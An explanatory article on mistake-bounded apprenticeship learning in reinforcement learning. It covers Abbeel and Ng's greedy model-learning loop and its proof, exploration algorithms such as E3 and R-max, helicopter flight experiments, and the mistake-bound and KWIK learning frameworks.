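# Mistake-bounded apprenticeship learning: how an agent can match its teacher with a limited number of demonstrations

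## What is the agent asked to do, and what is being bounded?

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of reinforcement learning, the form of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards. The agent, which can be a robot or any program that makes decisions, learns a task partly through its own trial and error and partly from a teacher who can already perform it. Mistake-bounded apprenticeship learning adds proofs that, under stated conditions, the agent falls short of its teacher only a limited number of times, so the teacher has to step in only a limited number of times. The founding results date from 2005 to 2011.

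The first of them, from Abbeel and Ng's *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2005), grew out of attempts to make a helicopter fly itself. A year earlier, the same two researchers had used the name "apprenticeship learning" for a different problem, which still causes confusion. In the earlier problem, the agent knows how its surroundings work but never sees the rewards, so it has to infer them from the teacher's behaviour. In the 2005 problem, the agent sees the rewards but doesn't know how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Because it sees the rewards, it can also outperform its teacher, which a pure imitator could do only by accident.

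### A corridor with ten rooms

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. One example is a corridor of ten rooms, each with two doors that look alike. The correct door leads to the next room, while the wrong one leads back to the entrance and ends the attempt. A prize worth 1 is behind the correct door of the tenth room.

The rooms are the states, and the actions are opening the left door and opening the right door. The transitions give, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. The reward is 1 for the last correct door and 0 for everything else. One attempt is an episode, and the horizon is the maximum number of steps in an episode, here ten. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything one needs to predict the next state and reward (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For example, how the agent got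 into room six does not affect what lies behind its doors.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Its value is the total reward it can expect to collect from a given start. A policy that picks the correct door everywhere has value 1, and one that tosses a coin in each room has value 1/1,024. Now suppose that every correct door jams one time in ten, and that a jam also ends the attempt. The best policy then succeeds with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, so its value drops to about 0.35. It fails two times in three and is still the best policy there is. Value is an average over luck, and nobody can read it off a single run. (Many papers drop the fixed horizon and instead multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay. A long enough fixed horizon approximates this as closely as one likes.)

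The agent isn't given the transitions at the start, so it learns a model that predicts where each action leads and what reward it brings. It passes this model to a planner, a program that computes the best policy for whatever model it receives. If the model is wrong about the places where that policy leads, the policy may do poorly in the real corridor, however good the planner is.

### Learning alone

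An agent without a teacher has to decide how much to trust an incomplete model. It can take the action that looks best so far, or try another in the hope of learning something useful for later. The simplest remedy is to act at random now and then, but this scales badly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a set of results on this problem, includes a chain of states much like the corridor and proves that with random exploration the number of tries can grow as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. The coin-tossing agent needs 1,024 attempts on average to find the prize once in the corridor, and more than a million if there are twenty rooms.

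Deliberate exploration avoids the blow-up. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), an algorithm that counts the agent's visits to each state. In a state it does not know well, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least. After enough visits the state counts as known, because the estimates there are then very probably close to the truth. The algorithm merges all other states into a single "unknown" state, and from any known state it computes two plans on this partial model. The first plan collects as much reward as the known states offer. The second plan tries to reach the unknown state, which is assigned the largest possible reward, Rmax, while every other state is assigned zero. The agent follows the first plan if its return is close enough to the best achievable, and otherwise follows the second.

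This works because the best policy for the true environment either earns nearly all its reward inside the known states or leaves them fairly often. In the first case, the planner can find a policy about as good within those states. In the second, some plan reaches an unknown state with a decent probability. Each such visit adds to that state's count, and a state becomes known after m visits, so with N states the agent can spend at most N × m steps in states it does not know.

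The R-max algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) combines the two plans into one. Its model starts out unrealistically optimistic, with every action in every state yielding the maximum reward, Rmax. Once the agent has tried an action in a state often enough, the observed data replace the optimistic entry. The agent always follows the best policy for its current model. It either collects about as much reward as the model predicts, and so is doing well, or reaches an entry it has not yet learned and gains data. Programmers had long used this "optimism under uncertainty" as a rule of thumb, and Brafman and Tennenholtz gave it a formal justification.

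In the corridor without jams, an agent that knows the doors always behave the same way needs to try each one only once, so it fails at most ten times. The general guarantee is far weaker because outcomes may be random and the agent must estimate their frequencies. Before R-max treats an entry as known, it requires a number of trials that includes the term (4 × N × T × Rmax / ε)³, where N is the number of states, T is roughly the time it takes for a good policy's value to become apparent, Rmax is the top reward and ε is the permitted shortfall. With N = 10, T = 10, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, that comes to 64 billion trials per entry. The standard of success throughout this literature is a "polynomial" bound, which rules out exponential growth but can still be very large. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) refined the bounds for several such algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, where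 they warn that worst-case figures can be too conservative for practical problems.

### The helicopter

An optimistic agent may try every wrong door, because it treats an untried door as the best one. In the corridor, a wrong door only means walking back to the entrance. Abbeel and Ng were working with a helicopter, and they considered E3 and similar algorithms unusable on it, because modeling the whole range of possible flight would require flying into states that end in a crash. Their other example was a chemical plant, where the danger is an explosion.

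The first crash in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter project happened while a human pilot was testing the helicopter's limits by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges. The strain on the rotor head made the assembly disintegrate in mid-air. No learning algorithm was flying, so the accident is not a test of E3. But an exploration policy deliberately seeks out unfamiliar manoeuvres, and the crash showed that some of these can destroy a helicopter. Abbeel and Ng report that none of the dozens of policies they had flown that simply tried to fly well ever jerked the helicopter about in that way.

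Guarantees for agents that explore without a teacher generally assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any error. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

### What the teacher provides

A teacher can do the dangerous part of the work, since someone who already has a policy for the task knows at least one good way to do it. In the theory, though, the teacher is just another policy, and Abbeel and Ng do not assume that it is a good one. The teacher can help the agent by providing a trace, answering a query, or taking over.

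A trace is a recorded run of the teacher's policy, with its states, actions and rewards. Abbeel and Ng gather all traces before the agent acts. *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes* (Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2010) spreads them over the agent's lifetime. The agent plays an episode. If the teacher believes they have a better policy for that episode, they perform the task from the same starting state while the agent observes. In the corridor, one trace reveals all ten doors. But a trace may not pass through the state where the agent went wrong, because a competent teacher may never go there.

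With a query, the agent decides when to get a demonstration. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which the agent may ask at any step, and the teacher demonstrates the one action they would take in the current state. In the corridor, the agent needs ten queries to learn what a single trace contains. But it gets the answer to a query before it opens the wrong door, whereas it gets a trace after the failed attempt.

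A takeover, in which the teacher interrupts and acts in the agent's place, also comes in time to prevent harm, provided the teacher is watching. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes the human supervisor by two functions, a gate and a policy. At each step, the gate gives the probability that the person acts instead of the agent, based on recent behaviour. The policy describes what the person does once in control.

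The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats such arrangements as trade-offs between safety, expert effort and how much of the task the help covers. An agent that decides when to call for help must be able to tell reliably when it doesn't know what to do. In the survey's example, ThriftyDAgger, a robot requests help in states it judges novel or risky, so the method works only as well as its estimates of novelty and risk. With takeovers, the teacher has to notice the trouble and so must keep watching.

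### "No worse than the teacher"

No finite amount of experience can show that two policies have exactly equal value when outcomes are random, so the guarantees include a margin, ε. The agent counts as no worse than the teacher when

V(agent) ≥ V(teacher) − ε,

where V is the value of each policy from the same starting state. If the teacher in the jamming corridor has value 0.35 and ε is 0.05, the agent needs at least 0.30. A second number, δ, is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails altogether, for instance because a door that almost never jams happened to jam on each of the first few tries and spoiled the model. A typical theorem then reads: with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds in all but a bounded number of episodes, and the bound is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Asking for a smaller ε or δ makes the bound larger.

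The inequality compares the agent with this particular teacher, so an agent that satisfies it may still perform poorly if the teacher does. It also compares values rather than scores from individual runs, so one unlucky run doesn't make a good policy a failure. Abbeel and Ng estimate the values by running each policy many times and averaging the scores.

### Four things to count

A bound on "mistakes" could limit any of several quantities. The corridor without jams shows how much they can differ. The table covers four agents whose teacher always picks the correct door. In the last row, one of the wrong doors opens onto a lift shaft.

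| Agent | Episodes worse than the teacher | Help given | Exploratory steps | Loss in a failed episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explores alone, optimistically | up to 10 | none | up to 20 | 1 |
| Never explores, gets a trace after a failure | at most 1 | at most 1 trace | none | 1 |
| Asks in every new room | none | 10 answers | none | – |
| Explores alone, finds the lift shaft | up to 10, the last of them final | none | up to 20 | 1, then all future reward |

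An agent that trusts a wrong model can fail without exploring, and exploration that lowers its return by less than ε does not count as failure. The number of demonstrations can also differ from the number of failures, since a nervous teacher might demonstrate after every episode, including those in which the agent did fine. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison try to keep demonstrations few but ask only that the number of poor steps the agent takes between them stay polynomial, because they consider a teacher's time far more valuable than an agent's.

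The size of the loss is the easiest of the four to overlook. The standard definition of efficient learning for a lone agent counts the steps on which the agent acts poorly, and Strehl and colleagues state explicitly that it doesn't limit how poorly the agent acts on those steps. An agent that walks back to the entrance ten times therefore has the same count of failures as one that walks back nine times and falls once.

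Regret combines the frequency and size of the agent's shortfalls into one number. It is the total reward the teacher would be expected to earn minus the total the agent is expected to earn while learning. If every episode starts afresh, every policy's value lies between 0 and Vmax, and the agent fails in at most B episodes, then its regret over K episodes is at most B × Vmax + ε × K. Failures contribute at most B × Vmax in total, but the bound keeps growing with K because a shortfall of up to ε is allowed in every episode. Plaut and colleagues set a stricter goal, that both the average regret per step and the rate of queries go to zero as the run gets longer.

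Plaut and colleagues also define the comparison so that the agent and the teacher start in the same state and each follows its own path. This matters when episodes do not start afresh, because an early fall down a lift shaft then counts against the agent at every later step at which the teacher would still have been collecting rewards. Comparing the two only in the states the agent reaches would leave out those later losses. All actions are equally useless at the bottom of the shaft, so by that measure the agent would be doing as well there as any teacher could.

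## Why can an agent that never explores on purpose still match its teacher?

Abbeel and Ng avoided the danger of exploration by leaving out anything like E3's second plan, which heads for unfamiliar states. Their agent records the teacher, fits a model to the recordings, and then always follows the policy with the highest value in that model. Researchers call such an agent greedy. It may settle into a bad habit and never collect the data that would correct it, but the 2005 proof shows that it can't get stuck much below the teacher's level.

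### The loop

At the start, the agent knows the states, the actions, the rewards, the horizon and how episodes begin. It lacks only the transitions, which are usually the hardest part to write down. The user chooses the permitted shortfall, α. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. The teacher performs the task N_T times. The agent records the traces and averages their total rewards, which gives an estimate of the teacher's value.
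2. The agent fits a model to everything recorded so far. With a finite number of states this is a matter of counting: if a door led to the next room in 90 tries out of 100, the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.9.
3. A planner finds a policy whose value in the model is within α/8 of the best possible.
4. The agent runs this policy k₁ times on the real system, records the runs and averages their total rewards.
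5. If the average is no more than α/2 below the teacher's estimate, the agent keeps the policy and stops. Otherwise it adds the failed runs to its data and goes back to step 2.

The teacher works only in step 1. Control engineers already did something similar by hand. They built a simulator from early data, and when a controller that worked in the simulator failed in reality, they adjusted the simulator until it predicted the failure. Abbeel and Ng present their analysis partly to explain when this practice can be expected to work.

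An agent that never explores on purpose still explores by mistake. In the corridor where the correct doors jam one time in ten, the teacher's value is about 0.35. The traces give the model good estimates for the ten correct doors and none for the other ten, so the program has to assume something about where those lead. If it assumes that an untried door is equally likely to lead to any of the ten rooms, the model gives the untried door in the first room a value of at least 0.55, because on average that door would skip several rooms. The greedy agent opens it and lands back at the entrance. After enough of these failures, the model gives that door a low value, and the agent goes back to the door the teacher used. If the program had instead assumed that untried doors lead nowhere, the agent would have taken the teacher's route from the start. The guarantee holds under either assumption.

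If the model overestimates the value of a door, the agent tries it and the resulting data correct the model. But the agent avoids a door whose value the model underestimates, so that error can last forever, even if the door hides a shortcut. This is why the guarantee compares the agent with its teacher, while E3's guarantee compares its agent with the best possible policy.

### What a partly wrong model can still get right

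The proof has to relate errors in the model's probabilities to errors in its values for policies. Abbeel and Ng do this with a version of the Simulation Lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced for E3. The error for a state and action is measured by variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities. If a door jams with probability 0.10 and the model has 0.12, the distance is 0.02.

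Write M for the real environment, M̂ for the model, and U for the value of a policy in either. Take any policy π and any set of state-action pairs, and suppose that two conditions hold:

- for every pair in the set, the model's transition probabilities are within distance ε of the true ones;
- in the real environment, a run of π stays inside the set from start to finish with probability at least 1 − η.

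Then

|U_M(π) − U_M̂(π)| ≤ H²εRmax + ηHRmax,

where H is the horizon and Rmax the largest reward for one step. With H = 10, Rmax = 1, ε = 0.001 and η = 0.01, each term comes to 0.1. The model's value for the policy is therefore within 0.2 of the truth, on a scale where the total reward can reach about 10.

The first term covers small errors that build up. Each step can add ε to the mismatch between the agent's predicted and actual position, so after t steps the mismatch is at most tε. Adding this up over ten steps, from t = 0 to t = 9, gives 45 × 0.001 = 0.045, and the lemma uses the looser bound H²ε = 0.1. The second term covers runs that leave the set. These happen with probability at most η, and the model may then be wrong about the run's entire reward, which is at most HRmax.

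*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the best possible form of the first term. For rewards between 0 and 1 that the agent knows exactly, it is H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε. At ε = 0.001 this is again about 0.045. At ε = 0.1 it is about 3.5, while H²ε is 10, which is uninformative. The older proofs add a new error at every step, as if the model could misplace more than 100% of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the predicted and real distributions, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its value at each step and can't fall below zero.

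The second condition matters most for apprenticeship because it concerns one policy at a time. The model only needs to be accurate in the states that policy reaches, so it can be accurate along the teacher's route even if it is very inaccurate about the rest of the building.

### Why the failures run out

Suppose α is 1 and the teacher's true value is 6. Abbeel and Ng choose N_T and k₁ large enough that, with high probability, every average over real runs is within α/16 of the true value it estimates, and the model's value for the teacher's policy is within α/8 of that policy's true value in every round of the loop.

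The model stays accurate for the teacher's policy from round to round. After enough traces, it is accurate for each state-action pair that the teacher visits often. The teacher has only a small probability η of visiting any of the other pairs, so the Simulation Lemma applies to its policy. Later data doesn't undo this, because each pair has its own count. Trying other pairs doesn't change its estimates, and further tries of the same pair are draws from the same distribution, whether the teacher or the agent makes them. If an action has up to S possible outcomes, then with probability 1 − δ, its estimated probabilities are within ε of the true ones after (S²/4ε²) × log(S²/δε) tries and stay within ε as more data arrives.

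Suppose a test fails, meaning the agent's average was more than 0.5 below the teacher's. Each average may be off by 1/16, so the true value of the agent's policy is below 5.625. In the model, the teacher's policy is worth at least 5.875, and the planner could have picked it. The planner gets within 1/8 of the best policy in the model, so the policy it picked has a model value of at least 5.75. The model therefore overestimates the value of the failed policy by at least 0.125, or α/8 in general.

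By the Simulation Lemma, the model's value for the policy would have been nearly right if the policy had almost always stayed among well-modelled pairs. It wasn't, so each real run of the policy must have had a probability of at least α/(16HRmax) of reaching a pair whose modelled transitions are off by more than α/(16H²Rmax). In the example, each run has at least a 1 in 160 chance of reaching a pair with an error above 1/1,600. These visits happen on the real system, so they produce data.

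A pair stops being badly modelled once the agent has visited it often enough, and there are only S × A pairs, where A is the number of actions. This limits the total number of visits to badly modelled pairs. Each failed round is likely to include some of these visits, so the number of failed rounds before the agent passes its test is also limited.

### Ten trillion demonstrations

Theorem 3 of the 2005 paper states the result. Let π be the policy on which the agent stops and π_T the teacher's. If N_T and k₁ are large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ

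U_M(π) ≥ U_M(π_T) − α,

and the number of rounds is at most polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ, H, Rmax, S and A. "Large enough" is itself polynomial in these quantities. The inequality follows almost directly from the stopping rule, since a measured shortfall of at most α/2 and two measurement errors of α/16 add up to 5α/8. The bound on the number of rounds is the part that needs the argument above.

For finite environments, Abbeel and Ng also give explicit figures, in their Lemma 6. It is enough to have

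N_T ≥ (4096 S³A H⁵Rmax³/α³) × log(256 H²Rmax S³A/αδ) traces,

k₁ ≥ (16²H²Rmax²/2α²) × log(8N_max/δ) runs per test,

and the number of rounds is then at most

N_max = (32HRmax/α) × [log(4/δ) + (16²H⁴Rmax² S³A/4α²) × log(64 H²Rmax S³A/αδ)].

A problem could be the same size as the corridor, with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, but give a reward of up to 1 at every step. If α is 1, about a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and δ is 0.1, the teacher must supply about 1.6 × 10¹³ traces, which would take more than 500,000 years at one trace per second. Each test consists of about 440,000 runs, and the loop may need up to 7.6 × 10¹² tests. Reducing α to 0.1 multiplies the number of traces by more than a thousand.

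The number is so large because the proof requires an error of at most 1/1,600 for every pair that the teacher visits at least once in 3,200 trials. Reaching that accuracy takes more than a billion visits to a pair, which means trillions of trials for a pair visited only once in 3,200. Some of the excess comes from the proof rather than the problem. For example, the bound on rounds treats each test as if it were a single run. The sharper form of the Simulation Lemma would only cut the number of traces to roughly a quarter.

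Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) report in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* that the loop needed at most three rounds on a real helicopter. Their model had only 18 coefficients to estimate because they had built in rigid-body physics and gravity. The theorem shows what affects the number of demonstrations needed, but it can't be used to decide how many to record.

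### One set of coefficients for every state

Counting doesn't work for a helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously, so that it practically never returns to exactly the same state. For such systems Abbeel and Ng proved a second version of the theorem. It assumes that the next state is

x_{t+1} = Aφ(x_t) + Bu_t + w_t,

where x_t is the current state, u_t the control input and w_t random noise from a normal distribution. The function φ, which the designer supplies, turns the state into a list of features and may be nonlinear. The agent estimates the matrices A and B by linear regression, with a small penalty on large coefficients. The bounds are now polynomial in the number of state variables and controls.

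The same coefficients serve for every state, so each measurement improves predictions everywhere. But a failed flight can also shift the coefficients and change the predictions along the teacher's route, whereas in the corridor, failed runs through other doors couldn't alter the figures for the teacher's doors. The failed flights also aren't independent samples, since each policy depends on all the data before it, including the noise. Ordinary statistical guarantees for regression assume independent samples, so the proof instead allows an adversary to choose where each later data point falls.

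The argument compares the true coefficients with an alternative set that predicts the teacher's route badly. After N_T traces, the alternative's total squared error is very probably larger than that of the true coefficients, by an amount proportional to N_T. From then on, the adversary picks the points. On any single point, the true coefficients have an expected squared error at least as low as the alternative's, so the gap tends to grow. Noise can still shrink the gap for a while, so the argument must determine whether noise can ever close it.

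Abbeel and Ng settle this by turning the gap between the two errors into a martingale, a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value always equals the current one, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. They then apply the Optional Stopping Theorem, which states that, under suitable conditions, no rule for when to leave a fair game gives an advantage. The probability that the rival ever makes up its deficit therefore falls exponentially with the size of the deficit. With enough traces, the regression very probably never selects the rival, however the later data arise. Abbeel and Ng extend this result from one rival to all bad coefficients at once by covering the range of possibilities with a finite set.

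The rest of the proof resembles the finite case, except that no pair is ever finished. Over N rounds, the number of badly predicted steps can grow only about as fast as √N, ignoring logarithms and constants. But each failed round has at least a fixed chance of adding a badly predicted step, so N failed rounds should produce a number proportional to N, which eventually exceeds the √N limit. If the limit were 100√N and N failed rounds produced N/10 badly predicted steps, the two would be equal at a million rounds, and the failures would have to stop by then.

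### Learning from a poor teacher

The theorem doesn't require a good teacher. Abbeel and Ng explain in a footnote that the proof uses the demonstrations only to make the initial model accurate for at least one good policy. A few good demonstrations among many bad ones would be enough, and bad demonstrations alone would also work if they visited the good parts of the state space.

For example, a teacher who tosses a coin at every door in the corridor without jams reaches the tenth room once in 512 attempts. Enough traces will still cover all twenty doors, and the model can then give the right value to a policy that always picks the correct door. But the number of traces required doubles with every extra room. The coin-tosser's value is also only 1/1,024, so an agent that stops when it matches this teacher will accept almost any policy. To benefit from the footnote, the user has to set the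 target at the value of the good policy.

Abbeel and colleagues relied on this sort of coverage for their helicopter. For flips and rolls, they estimated the model from five minutes of flight in which the pilot moved each of the four controls back and forth at a range of frequencies. The helicopter stayed upright throughout, because their sensors worked less well upside down. The resulting model was good enough for flips and rolls without further rounds of the loop. For funnels, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its nose or tail towards the centre, they added recordings of the pilot flying funnels and went through the loop twice.

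But moving each control through a range of frequencies is exploration. The program didn't need to explore partly because a human pilot already had, using judgement about what the machine could withstand. The project's first crash had shown that this judgement can be wrong.

### When no available model is right

Both versions of the theorem assume that the agent can learn the correct model. This holds automatically in a finite environment with properly chosen states, because counting transitions can reproduce any set of transition probabilities. It is a strong assumption when the agent learns the model by regression. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post about the 2005 paper, criticizes the planning step for a related reason. The step builds an approximate policy on an approximate model, a "double approximation" that the post says learning methods should generally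 avoid.

If the program used a single estimate of how often any door jams, the first step of the proof would fail. Say the teacher's doors jam one time in ten and the other doors jam half the time. As failed runs through the other doors accumulated, the estimate would move towards one half, and the model would undervalue the teacher's route. The planner could then pick a policy worse than the teacher's without overestimating that policy's value.

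Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed learning without this assumption. They first consider an agent that fits its model once, for example to an expert's demonstrations, and then plans. Their bound on its shortfall multiplies the model's average error by the mismatch between how often a policy visits each state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the training data. The bound includes the learned policy's own mismatch, which has no upper limit. Where data are scarce, the model may predict much better outcomes than the agent would actually get, so the planner may choose actions that lead there. The learned policy can then be arbitrarily worse than the one that supplied the data.

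Adding the agent's own runs to the data, as the 2005 loop does, addresses this problem but creates another, because the demonstrations become a shrinking share of the data. Ross and Bagnell propose drawing half of each round's new data from the current policy and half from demonstrations, or from another source that covers the places good policies visit. Their guarantee then no longer includes the learned policy's mismatch. Either the agent finds a good policy, or no model in the class fits the combined data well and the designer needs a better class.

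They tested this on the helicopter simulator from the 2005 work. The task was to hover in strong random disturbances, with and without a control delay that the linear model couldn't represent. The 2005 loop improved on its initial policy and then levelled off. With the balanced data, the agent kept improving and eventually outperformed the expert controller. On a nose-in funnel manoeuvre, the 2005 loop again improved only slightly. The repair requires little extra work in theory, but it changes what the teacher has to do, since demonstrations or something equivalent must keep arriving.

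The original loop appears to work better in real flights than in the simulator. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, concede that the correct-model assumption is "highly unlikely to hold true" for their helicopter. Even so, adding data from the first autonomous run of an aerobatic show cut the typical position error from 3.29 metres to 1.75. The pilot agreed that the program's flying was better than the demonstrations. One likely reason for the difference from the simulator is that the 2010 system fitted local corrections along each manoeuvre, so data from one stretch barely distorted predictions for another. A handful of rounds also adds too few failed runs to outweigh the pilot's data.

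*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same loop to train robot arms. Its model is a video generator that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after a given movement. Such models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, and they overestimate what the robot's actions will achieve. The 2005 proof relies on the same kind of overestimate. *VLAW* lets the robot act, retrains the generator on the robot's successes and failures, and then trains the policy on imagined runs from the improved generator. On five kinds of task, including stacking blocks and opening a book, the success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. *VLAW* attributes an improvement of 11.6% to the imagined runs.

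Guo and colleagues also keep using the original demonstration data when they retrain the generator, much as Ross and Bagnell recommend. Their policy copies successful runs, real and imagined, instead of searching for the best plan in the model, so neither theorem covers it directly. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes a variant that adds imagined runs to the training data only after checking task progress and whether the video is consistent with the robot's actions. In *Rollback* (2026), too, the policy's real experience keeps correcting the model in which it trains.

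### How safe is a greedy agent?

Abbeel and Ng recommend the greedy loop for machines that can break because exploitation policies "tend to be more benign" than exploratory ones. They observed this in their own flights, and it is plausible, since a policy that tries to fly well avoids whatever the model predicts will go badly. The theorem neither supports nor contradicts it. The theorem limits the number of rounds, but each round contains k₁ runs, and any of them may lose all the available reward. It also assumes that every run starts afresh, which is impossible once the helicopter is destroyed.

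In the proof for finite environments, a greedy policy fails its test only if the model overrated it, which happens only if the policy is likely to reach states with too little data. This gives some cause for worry, because a competent pilot avoids states that end in a crash, so the traces contain the least data about the states where a wrong prediction does the most harm. If the wrong door in the first room opens onto a lift shaft, an agent that assumes untried doors lead to random rooms will open it in its first test. The theorem doesn't distinguish between this agent and one that assumes the worst about untried doors, which would stay on the teacher's route but miss any shortcut.

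The helicopter work also shows how much depended on the engineers. The first controllers that Abbeel and colleagues computed in 2006 flew badly on the real helicopter, switching the controls rapidly between low and high values. Adding a penalty for abrupt control changes solved this for the funnels, but flips and rolls need some abrupt changes and required a more elaborate design. The theorem takes the rewards as given, but the team had to find the right balance among 24 separate terms. An algorithm for inferring that balance from the pilot's flying often produced weights that were unsafe to fly, so they adjusted the weights by hand.

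## What kinds of environment can be modelled with a bounded number of errors?

Abbeel and Ng's proofs for finite environments and for linear dynamics both show a limit on how often the agent can meet a transition that its model predicts badly. In 2010 Walsh and colleagues turned this limit into a general condition by asking which models an agent can learn with a bounded number of wrong predictions. These include models of some environments in which an agent on its own would need exponentially many attempts.

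The problem here is to predict the next state or the reward from a state and an action. The designer supplies a hypothesis class, a set of candidate rules for making this prediction, and the theory assumes that the true rule is among them. In this part of the theory, a mistake is a wrong prediction rather than a poor action.

An adversary picks the inputs, as in Abbeel and Ng's proof for linear dynamics, so any bound also holds for an agent whose earlier errors lead it into unusual states.

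### Counting wrong predictions

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied learners that must always make a prediction. Each trial has three steps:

1. The learner receives an input, which is a list of n features, each on or off.
2. It predicts one of two outputs, such as "works" or "fails".
3. It finds out whether the prediction was correct, and may then change its rule.

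A class is learnable in the mistake-bound (MB) sense if some learner makes only a polynomial number of mistakes, whichever rule in the class is true and whatever inputs an adversary picks. There is no noise, so the same input always has the same output. The bound limits the total number of mistakes but not when they happen. The adversary can repeat one easy input a million times and then switch to a new one, so a long run of correct predictions doesn't show that the learner has finished learning.

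*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a bar where fights sometimes break out. Suppose the bar has 20 regulars. One is a troublemaker, and there is a fight whenever this person is in, unless a second regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner sees who is in and wants to predict whether there will be a fight. There are more than a million possible groups of regulars, but only 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker.

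Littlestone's halving algorithm keeps a list of the pairs that fit the evenings so far and predicts what most of them imply. Each wrong prediction removes at least half the list. Eight halvings reduce 380 pairs to one, so the owner makes at most eight mistakes. For any finite class, the bound is the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses. The drawback is that the list can be far too long to store when the class is large.

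### Answering "I don't know"

Li and his co-authors wanted a definition that suited agents exploring alone, such as R-max, which need to tell what they have learned from what they haven't. Their "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner may decline to predict, but it must not be wrong. The designer fixes the hypothesis class, a margin ε and a failure probability δ, and an adversary picks the true rule. Every step then goes as follows:

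1. The adversary picks an input.
2. The learner either predicts an output or answers "I don't know".
3. If it predicts, the prediction must be within ε of the true output. A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure. The learner gets no feedback on its predictions.
4. If it answers "I don't know", it observes the output, possibly with noise.

A class is KWIK-learnable if a run fails with probability at most δ and the number of "I don't know" answers is at most some B(ε, δ) that is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

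A bar owner who follows these rules predicts only when all the remaining pairs agree. Otherwise the owner answers "I don't know", sees what happens that evening and crosses off at least one pair. The owner never makes a wrong prediction but may answer "I don't know" up to 379 times, while the halving algorithm makes at most eight mistakes.

KWIK learners can handle random outcomes, which Littlestone's cannot. If a door jams at random one time in ten, no learner can predict each jam with a bounded number of errors, but a KWIK learner can estimate the probability of a jam. It answers "I don't know" until it has seen enough tries, then reports the fraction that jammed. Li and colleagues show that 1/(2ε²) × ln(2/δ) tries are enough for the estimate to be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. An estimate within 0.05 of the truth with probability 95% takes 738 tries.

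### A definition that covers both

The mistake-bounded predictor (MBP) of Walsh and colleagues may be wrong, as in Littlestone's model, and its observations may be noisy, as in the KWIK model. At every step:

1. The learner receives an input from the adversary.
2. It must predict an output.
3. Whatever it predicted, it then observes the output, possibly with noise.

A mistake is a prediction that differs from the true output by more than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes must stay below a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the complexity of the class. Because the learner sees only a noisy observation of the true output, it may never find out which of its predictions were mistakes. For example, if the learner predicts a 30% chance that a door will jam and the true chance is 10%, seeing the door open doesn't reveal the difference.

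Every KWIK-learnable class is also MBP-learnable, because a KWIK learner can be turned into an MBP learner by replacing each "I don't know" with an arbitrary guess. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the KWIK learner's own predictions are within ε, so only the guesses can be mistakes, and there are at most B(ε, δ) of them. The MBP learner must pass an observation to the KWIK learner only when the KWIK learner answered "I don't know", and discard the rest, because the KWIK guarantee holds only under that rule.

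Every MB-learnable class is also MBP-learnable. MB classes have no noise, so the observation is the true output, and with only two possible outputs, a learner told that its prediction is wrong can infer the right one. The two protocols are then the same. The MBP classes therefore include jamming doors, which have no mistake bound in Littlestone's sense, and the rules of a combination lock, which no KWIK learner can learn efficiently.

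### The combination lock

A lock with five switches opens when switches 1 and 3 are on, whatever the positions of the others. The learner knows that the rule is a conjunction, meaning that certain switches must all be on, but doesn't know which ones. The string 11101 represents the setting in which every switch except the fourth is on.

The standard MB learner for conjunctions starts with the strictest rule, that all five switches must be on. Whenever the lock opens when the learner predicted it wouldn't, the learner removes from the rule every switch that was off, because the lock can open without them.

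| Setting | Prediction | Result | Struck out | Learner's rule afterwards | Rules that fit the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | – | – | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on | 32 |
| 11101 | stays shut | opens | 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 5 on | 16 |
| 10110 | stays shut | opens | 2 and 5 | 1 and 3 on | 4 |

After two mistakes the learner has the correct rule. It can never strike out switch 1 or 3, since both are on whenever the lock opens, so its rule is always at least as strict as the true one and it never predicts that the lock will open when it won't. Every mistake removes at least one unnecessary switch from the rule, so this lock allows at most three mistakes, and a lock with n switches allows at most n. In the lecture notes *Mistake-Bounded Learning*, Kanade proves a bound of n + 1 for rules that may also require some switches to be off. That learner starts with 2n conditions, requiring each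 switch to be both on and off. The first time the lock opens, the learner removes exactly half of them, and each later mistake removes at least one more.

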